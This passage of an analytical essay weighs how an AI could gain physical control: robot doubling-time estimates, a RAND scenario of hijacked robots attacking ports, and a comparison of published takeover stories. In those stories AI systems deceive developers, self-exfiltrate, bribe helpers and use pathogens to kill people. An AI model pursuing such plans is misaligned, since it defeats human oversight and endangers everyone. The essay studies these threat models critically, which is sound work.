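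Its preferred method compares the value of factories and equipment with what they produce in a year. In 2022, US manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and produced $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that output consisted of new factories and equipment, replacing the original stock would take

$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

(The note writes billions instead of trillions and inverts its ratios, but its answer of about two years is correct.) Forethought then adjusts this estimate to a year or less. Doubling might take longer because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour. But automated factories could run all night, and better management by AI might make doubling two to four times as fast.

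The other method asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and got twice as much done in each would do $240,000 of work. If it cost $100,000, it would repay that in

$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.42 \text{ years},$$

or five months. Forethought considers this too fast, because the $100,000 covers only the use of a factory that already exists. Doubling the number of robots would take new factories, and putting one up in weeks would be extremely expensive, if anyone could do it at all. That lengthens the estimate to one to two years. Cheap AI labour then shortens it again. If half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking, such as design and management, removing that cost would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

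The payback time is very sensitive to how good the robot is, as the same arithmetic shows with other inputs:

| Cost of robot | Hours, compared with one worker | Work done per hour, compared with one worker | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3 times | Twice as much | 5 months |
| $100,000 | 3 times | The same | 10 months |
| $100,000 | 3 times | Half as much | 20 months |
| $100,000 | The same | Half as much | 5 years |
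| $24,000 | 3 times | Twice as much | 5 weeks |

The last row uses the average price of a humanoid in 2025, but no robot at that price comes close to doing the work of six people.

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before they become half as expensive to make, at which point the growth rate would double. If the first doublings take $T$ years each, and the rate doubles after every $n$ of them, the total time is

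$$nT + \frac{nT}{2} + \frac{nT}{4} + \dots = 2nT.$$

This comes to six years with one-year doublings and $n = 3$, and 20 years with two-year doublings and $n = 5$. The formula implies an infinite number of robots by then, so something would have to slow the growth earlier. Forethought uses biology to estimate how fast robot populations could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

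Present growth is far slower than this. The world's stock of industrial robots grew 9 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in about eight years. Humanoid shipments have more than doubled in a year, but from a tiny base, and going from 50,000 humanoids to a billion would take more than 14 doublings.

### What the estimates assume

The estimate depends mostly on its assumption about robot control. Once robots can do every physical job as well as a person, a doubling time of one to a few years is plausible, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. But the estimate does not include a date for robots reaching that standard, which is what Cotra and Lee were mainly arguing about.

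Forethought also treats all manufacturing equipment as interchangeable in its capital figure. Brewing equipment can't make electric motors, so the equipment that makes other equipment would have to multiply first. That equipment needs mines, power stations and railways, which aren't part of the $5.4 trillion.

A single scarce part can hold up production. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets had affected production of Tesla's humanoid. JawaPos reports a restriction in the other direction, a July 2026 ban by the US Federal Communications Commission on imports of Chinese humanoids. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast summary, objects that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturing back more than design has. Forethought accepts in its note that growth would slow if one kind of equipment was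 harder to multiply than the rest. A very capable AI might design around some shortages, but it would still have to test each substitute and build the machinery to make it.

Forethought replies that raw material shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or mined more. Critics answer that past growth was slow enough to give people time to do this. An economy growing by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, whereas yearly doublings would multiply demand for materials by about 1,000 in a decade. A new copper mine often takes more than ten years to open. Energy also limits how fast factories could multiply. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so factories that ran on their own panels couldn't double every week with today's technology. Better panels or another source of power could remove that limit,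 but someone would have to develop them first.

So the estimate supports a change that takes years, and the weekly doublings are much more speculative. Over years, people would have time to notice and respond if they were still in charge. But they might not want to stop it. Forethought expects governments and companies to push for this growth because it would bring wealth and military strength.

### Taking over robots that people have built

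An AI might not have to build any robots. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers what would happen if a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own took control of robots that people already use. The paper counts self-driving vehicles and drones as robots. The attacker would need a weakness that many of the machines shared, and AI able to direct them all at once.

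In the main example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by delivering explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out, and self-driving locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be at direct risk, and the United States loses a third of its container capacity. Repairs might be slow, because there could be too few trained people left if robots had taken over that kind of work.

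The attacker skips the whole process that Forethought describes. Owners have already paid for the machines, charged them and placed them near people and fuel tanks. Lee's objection that an AI would need factories and permits doesn't apply, because ordinary businesses got the permits. The remaining problem is computer security. Under the grading rule, driving a connected truck into a road junction is a grade 0 step. Loading the explosives is grade 1 because people would have to help, unless a robot on site can do it.

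Existing robots have the kind of weakness the attack requires. In September 2025, two security researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree models, including a humanoid, that gave an attacker full control and could spread to other robots nearby. According to Counterpoint figures in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), Agibot and Unitree shipped about 74 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, so flaws in the two companies' software could affect most new humanoids. An attacker may not need a flaw like the one in Unitree's robots. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that robots steered by language models can inherit the models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which carefully worded requests get a model to ignore its safety rules.

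The threat from hijacked robots is currently limited by the kinds of machines available. Industrial arms are mostly fixed in place, and most of the 34 million consumer robots sold in 2025 were household machines like vacuum cleaners. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Cars and drones are more dangerous, even without hands. A hijacked fleet is also a one-time supply. Its machines break down and their owners can switch off the chargers, so it is better suited to mass harm than to holding power for decades.

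If people deploy enough robots to run mines, power stations and robot factories, an AI that took control of these robots and facilities could maintain itself without human workers. People would have built them for ordinary commercial reasons. The speed of a takeover would then depend on how quickly companies had deployed robots, and an AI with no pressing deadline could wait for them to do so.

Vermeer and colleagues would give each robot only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires. They also suggest allowing software updates only through a cable at an approved charging station. This would stop someone from hijacking robots over the air, but not an attacker who had already corrupted the manufacturer's update. They also propose a secure radio link through which authorised people could take control, which would help stop a runaway robot but would give attackers another system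 to break into. Companies have a strong reason to resist limits because the most useful robots are also the most dangerous ones to lose control of.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The last of Forethought's stages would replace large machines with microscopic ones. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed factories that build things by placing molecules precisely. Small machines can work and reproduce faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms. If such machines could make almost anything, including copies of themselves, an AI that controlled them would not need human workers or large numbers of ordinary robots.

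Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that the general version of this was impossible. The tools would be made of atoms too, so they would be too thick for several to fit around one reaction ("fat fingers"), and the atoms they moved would often stick to them ("sticky fingers"). Drexler answered that he had never proposed picking up single atoms with fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in a controlled way, and living cells already build complex structures with molecular machinery. Smalley replied that cells do this in water, with a limited range of materials.

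Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that such machines could build computer chips or steel beams, or work much faster than living things do. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems might reach, and called for experiments. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory since then.

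Some people expect a superintelligent AI to design one largely by calculation. The main reason to doubt this is that exact calculations quickly become impossible as a system grows. Describing a quantum system of $n$ interacting parts, each with two possible states, can take $2^n$ numbers. For 300 parts, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that work well for many molecules, but they need experiments to learn where the approximations fail. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on more than 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades.

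A cleverer AI could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still need equipment precise enough to make the first parts, and someone to operate it. Until robots can operate this equipment, an AI trying to skip the robot stage would depend on human laboratory workers.

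## How published takeover stories reach physical control

Anyone who writes a detailed AI takeover story has to decide who will operate the machinery. Writers tend to spend much longer on how the AI escapes or deceives its developers. The move from computers to factories, laboratories or weapons may take only a few paragraphs. Those paragraphs matter most to a skeptic like Lee, who doubts that an AI could obtain physical resources however clever it was.

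### The stories

The most detailed takeover story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which has two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee overseeing a fictional American company votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against them. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government while a rival AI advises China's. After an arms race, the two countries agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves neither country and kills everyone in 2030.

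Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, spends months gathering money and helpers, and causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on it. It later becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs people.

Sable differs somewhat from present-day language models because it has long-term memory and thinks as one mind across 200,000 chips. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video by AI in Context that retells the story with a more familiar kind of AI. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context thinks more capable versions of today's technology might be enough. None of the eight changes it lists concerns who does the physical work.

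In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI in training reads about a fictional evil AI called Clippy, begins to suspect that it is Clippy, and acts accordingly. It escapes through a badly programmed website, and most of the plot takes about a week.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote five short stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, which is slightly broader than extinction. They sort scenarios into five categories by who, if anyone, intended to kill. In one category nobody did, and in the others the intent lies with a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches. An intention to kill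 only some people still counts if nearly everyone dies as a result.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), an AI called U3 speeds up its developer's research, hides its goals and gains covert control over the company's computers, while competition leads people to ignore the warnings. U3 gets this far before it needs anyone to do physical work for it. Taking over computers in this way is grade 0, and the physical comparison begins after that point.

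| | *AI 2027*, race ending | The Sable story | *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the physical work | Paid workers under AI direction, then robots | Bribed or deceived helpers and ordinary workers, then androids, then molecular machines | Hacked drones, then nanomachines |
| What the AI must know | Politics; how to design factories, robots and weapons | Fraud and persuasion; virology; later, molecular engineering | Software flaws and how to manipulate people; later, nanotechnology |
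| When humans lose control | About the end of 2027 | During the pandemic | Within about a week |
| When people stop being necessary | By late 2029 | About three years after Sable's training | Once the nanomachines work |
| When humans die | Mid-2030 | Many in the pandemic, the rest after the third year | After the first week |
| Support the authors give | Historical comparisons and rough calculations | Details offered as illustrations; only the ending is a prediction | Machine-learning research, mostly for the digital steps |
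| Class for loss of control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Class for the deaths | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Critch and Tsimerman's stories are much shorter and offer no calculations. They present them as possibilities that people can still avoid.

| Who intends to kill | Who does the physical work | How people die | When people stop being necessary | Class as told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots that people bought | Machines take over farmland and most people starve | From about 2030 | 2 |
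| States | Drones and automated industry | Automatic retaliation escalates into a world war | Before the war ends | 2 |
| Institutions | A robotics company's machines | A company at war with governments releases pathogens | About 2029, for the companies | 2 |
| Individuals | Terrorists with AI help | An attack they have rehearsed in simulation | Never | 1 |
| The AI itself | Human staff and soldiers, then robots | AI systems use people and other living things as raw material | After a war that the AI's side wins | 2 |

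### Robots that people want to build

In Kokotajlo et al.'s *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders by December 2027. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, even though Agent-5 has no army. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through the existing government instead.

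In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and officials waive most regulations. High pay attracts workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere. They build factories while Agent-5 directs every detail through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. By late 2029 only a few niche industries, such as those selling old equipment for scrap, still have anything to sell to the robot economy.

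Lee's objection about permits and suspicious officials doesn't apply here because the officials want the factories. *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A short summary of the scenario by the same team says the rollout isn't very difficult because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

The speed of the robot build-up is harder to believe. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 20 times the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. In an appendix, *AI 2027* compares the build-up to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. It guesses that a million superintelligent AIs could direct such a conversion about five times faster, but calls this guess very uncertain.

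Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and was producing about one bomber an hour by 1944. Doing this five times faster would take roughly seven months, which is about the pace the story requires. But Ford was making an aircraft that already flew, whereas Agent-5's factory designs are generations ahead of anything people have built. Someone would have to test them and fix whatever went wrong.

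The authors also estimate how quickly a factory can produce its own weight in goods. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet of floor space and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. They don't know its weight, so they compare it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet. If the factory weighs the same per square foot, it produces its own weight in

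$$\frac{365{,}000 \times 4.5/2.77}{1{,}500{,}000} \approx 0.4 \text{ years},$$

or about five months. This shows that a modern factory can turn out a great deal of heavy machinery. It doesn't show that a factory could copy itself in five months, because the steel, glass and batteries come from other factories and the plant makes cars rather than the presses and robots that make cars. The authors accept that the early robot economy would depend heavily on supplies from the human one.

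AI 2027 reports about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The specialists it mentions work on AI governance and AI research, so this is better support for the scenario's political events than for its claims about factories.

In a November 2025 note, the authors say they don't know exactly when AI will match people. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. A later date wouldn't make the physical part of the plot much less plausible, since companies would have had longer to improve and deploy robots before the AI needed them.

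If people refused to build the robots, Agent-5 would keep its political influence but still depend on human workers, so it couldn't kill them without losing its power supply. The plot would be much closer to gradual disempowerment, with a real chance that people would notice and withdraw their labour.

Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story works the same way, but ordinary customers do what governments do in *AI 2027*. From 2027, people buy humanoids for laundry, deliveries and office work. Some countries later give robots legal rights, including the right to hold office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outnumber human workers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and people no longer have the money or votes to prevent it.

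The AI takeover in this story relies almost entirely on robots for physical control. Without them, people would still run the farms and power stations, and the economy would collapse if those people starved. The story's dates already look too early, since very few humanoid robots were doing useful work in late 2026. The story could still happen later, but it would take a long series of political choices as well as good robots.

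In the story about states, automation first makes countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose from war. They then replace soldiers with tens of millions of drones and program them with "red lines" that trigger an attack when crossed. Crossing one sets off a response that crosses another, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak. The machines keep fighting even as the people they were defending die. If human soldiers and factory workers were still essential, the war would run out of both long before it had killed nearly everyone. The war could still cause mass harm, because that requires only weapons that armies have already built and connected.

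### Pathogens before and after the robots

Pathogens appear in both *AI 2027* and the Sable story, but their roles differ. In *AI 2027*, the robots come before the pathogens. Consensus-1 already has a self-sufficient economy by 2030, and people know that it could overpower them. It kills most of the population with biological weapons and the survivors with drones, because they are in the way of its expansion.

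In the Sable story, the AI uses a pathogen before it can manage without people. Sable worries about rival AIs, some of them in military laboratories that it can't reach over a network. It wants to weaken human control without destroying the power stations and chip factories it depends on, so it designs a disease that lets it choose whom to save.

People who catch the virus have a mild illness and develop cancer about a month later. A smaller version of Sable can propose a cure for an individual patient after analysing the person's genome for an hour, so governments devote the world's AI chips to running it. If each analysis took up one machine for that hour, treating 8.2 billion people within 30 days would require

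$$\frac{8.2 \times 10^9}{30 \times 24} \approx 11.4 \text{ million}$$

machines running day and night. The developers soon halve the time per patient, but whoever controls the queue would still have great power. After six months a tenth of the population has died. The shortage of workers ends any resistance to automation, and factories begin making androids to replace the dead.

This is a clever answer to AI Impacts' objection that an AI would doom itself by killing the people who keep it running, but it requires a lot of knowledge. If Cotra is right that AI depends on tens of millions of people, say 30 million, then 3 million of them would die at the average death rate. Sable would have to know which workers were hard to replace, in every country and at every small supplier, and get cures to them without revealing whom it was favoring.

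Without the pandemic, Sable would still have money, helpers and many users, but it would have to wait for companies to automate on their own schedule, which would also give its rivals more time. The middle of the story therefore depends mostly on the disease, which turns an AI with influence into one that people can't switch off.

The main criticism of the killing in *AI 2027* comes from *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He calls this step "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes", objects that only one side in the story gets AI superpowers, and asks what would happen if both did.

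By 2030 in *AI 2027*, people have no loyal AI as strong as Consensus-1, because both superpowers have replaced their own AIs with it and it has captured their political institutions. A comparable AI that was loyal to people could help them detect a new pathogen, clean the air in buildings and develop treatments before the attacker struck. That is a good objection to a surprise attack in a world with many competing AIs, but it applies to this story only if the earlier part, in which people lose control, is changed. Stopping the disease alone wouldn't save them, since Consensus-1 also has the drones.

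Buterin's argument applies more strongly to stories in which a pathogen has to work before the attacker controls the physical world. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, robotics companies have fleets that can mine, manufacture and reproduce themselves by 2029. The companies come into armed conflict with governments. One company secretly uses its robots to build a laboratory, makes pathogens and a vaccine for its own staff, and tries to use them as bargaining leverage. The bargaining fails and most humans die within months. Governments in that world would presumably have powerful AI too, so their defences could decide the outcome.

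The company's robots make the secret easier to keep, but they aren't necessary. Trained staff could run the laboratory, with a greater risk that one of them would refuse or talk. The story is class 2 as told, but another route to the same mass death is class 1.

### Helpers and alternative channels

Before the pandemic, Sable gets a human intermediary to install advanced robots in a remote barn. It bribes researchers, funds questionable laboratories abroad and promotes laboratory automation. The virus emerges from an institute in San Francisco, where a researcher says he was trying to make a beneficial virus his AI had suggested. A distracted security monitor and noisy neighbours help it spread.

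On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligent AI might need no robots, just "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". Two skilled and willing people are a more realistic workforce for starting a pandemic than a secret army, but they can't keep a civilisation running afterwards. In the Sable story, millions of other workers do that without knowing whom they are helping.

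*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the same website, argues that closing these channels one by one wouldn't change the outcome in the long run, because any channel through which an AI can do good also lets it do harm. It says that even if the internet and the companies that make DNA to order were secured, a rogue superintelligence could start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory.

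Alternatives help most when they don't all rely on the same difficult step. Suppose there are $k$ independent ways to get helpers, each with probability $p$ of working, and every plan then has to get through one further step with probability $s$. The chance of success is

$$s\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr).$$

In an invented example, an AI has five independent ways to get helpers, each with a 30 percent chance of working. At least one works about 83 percent of the time, but if there is a further step with a 10 percent chance of working, the plan succeeds only about 8 percent of the time. A religion and a barn full of robots are different sources of physical help, but both might still have to produce a working pathogen. Closing off one source may therefore achieve little, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, while making a shared step harder could achieve a lot.

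Their more general answer is that the details were never predictions. They compare the contest to a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. People can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is persuasive about planning, but Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent. If it had only a king and pawns, an ordinary club player would beat it. An AI without machines or workers starts a physical contest in a similar position. The analogy assumes that the AI could get them in time, which is the point in dispute.

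Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI that itself intends to kill has many more human helpers. A social taboo prevents highly capable AI from operating robots in public, so companies run by AI employ people to carry out its instructions. Many employees realise that a robot could do their job if the law allowed it. Then a social media AI, which has some robots for an entertainment show, uses one to deliver a bag of cash to an employee at an AI company. The employee, bribed and slightly frightened, copies the company's AI for the social media AI. The two AIs take over the internet and many of the world's robots.

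In this scenario, more than a few percent of humanity, though less than half, chooses to support the AIs, and their side wins a global war. Even 5 percent would be about 410 million people, far more than chatbots have ever persuaded to join an army. Without these recruits, the AIs would have to win with whatever robots already existed, because they build enough robots to run the economy without people only after the war.

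In the story about individuals, people use highly realistic simulators of the physical and social world for business and entertainment, and groups that want to kill everyone use them to rehearse. By the time they attack, they have corrected the mistakes that would normally ruin such a plan. The attackers do the physical work themselves, without an army, and the AI provides a good physical world model, which LeCun says language models lack. If the model's predictions were poor, the attackers would learn the wrong lessons from rehearsing. This is the only one of the eight stories that depends mostly on the AI's physical understanding rather than on robots or helpers.

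### Technology that replaces industry

Gwern's AI, by then called Clippy, moves too fast to build factories. It steals cryptocurrency and rents computing power, using synthetic faces for any video calls with sales staff. It then finds a flaw in widely used software and uses it to take over about a billion devices.

Clippy's first physical attack uses other people's machines. It sends hacked drones to a national laboratory where a rival AI has detected the danger. The resulting fire and power outage trigger the laboratory's own safety devices, which use explosives to cut its power and data connections. Firefighters and soldiers then keep everyone away, which prevents repairs. Clippy needs to know how people and safety systems will react, but the drones' existing controllers fly them.

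After a week, an improved version of the AI starts making hardware for itself. It can learn to control an unfamiliar robot body in seconds, far beyond what current models have managed in robot tests. It also turns to nanomachines that can consume people. Gwern imagines an ecosystem of simpler machines rather than a single tiny machine that can take apart any molecule, which he says thermodynamics and chemistry don't permit. The simpler machines are loosely inspired by xenobots, small living structures that researchers have built from frog cells.

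Xenobots are real, but they are a long way from machines that could destroy humanity. The published research Gwern grounds his story in, on how AI improves with more computing power, supports the earlier, digital part of the plot much better than the physical part. Without nanomachines, Clippy would control a huge number of computers, but people would still run the power stations. It would have to hide or negotiate for years, so the story couldn't end in weeks.

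Sable takes the same shortcut later. About three years after its training, it learns to redesign its own mind, becomes superintelligent and spends about a week developing tiny factories that work like an improved version of the cell's protein-making machinery. These lead to machines that copy themselves, perhaps every hour. Sable probably kills people itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares add that waste heat or the loss of sunlight would kill them anyway.

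Sable could get by without this technology for longer than Clippy, because it already has androids and a cooperative human workforce. The androids would have to learn every job in the supply chain before Sable could safely let the last workers die. This training could take decades if Lee is right about repairs and know-how.

### The gap between losing control and dying

In *AI 2027*, people lose control about two and a half years before they die. They still do nearly all the physical work at that point, so the loss of control is class 1. The deaths are class 2, because Consensus-1 intends to go on without people and does. The Sable story follows the same pattern, though it is less clear when people lose control. The pandemic seems the best candidate, since afterwards people can't switch Sable off without giving up their medical treatment.

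*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is class 0 for loss of control only because the takeover happens so fast. Workers at power stations and data centres would keep working as usual for a week. If Clippy had to stay in control for ten years, it would need their continued cooperation or robots to replace them, and the class would rise to 1 or 2.

In Critch and Tsimerman's stories about institutions and individuals, people decide to attack and use AI to do it, so there is no separate loss of control to AI. In their story about AI with its own intent, the survivors of the war live pleasantly under AI rule for some time. They don't notice that robots are replacing them because they can no longer investigate.

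*AI 2027* predicts that a gap like this would work against people, even though it gives them time to discover the danger while the AI still needs them. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it attacks because it wants to be sure of winning. Meanwhile, diseases disappear, incomes rise, and AI safety seems solved to most people, who trust Consensus-1 more with every week that passes without a betrayal.
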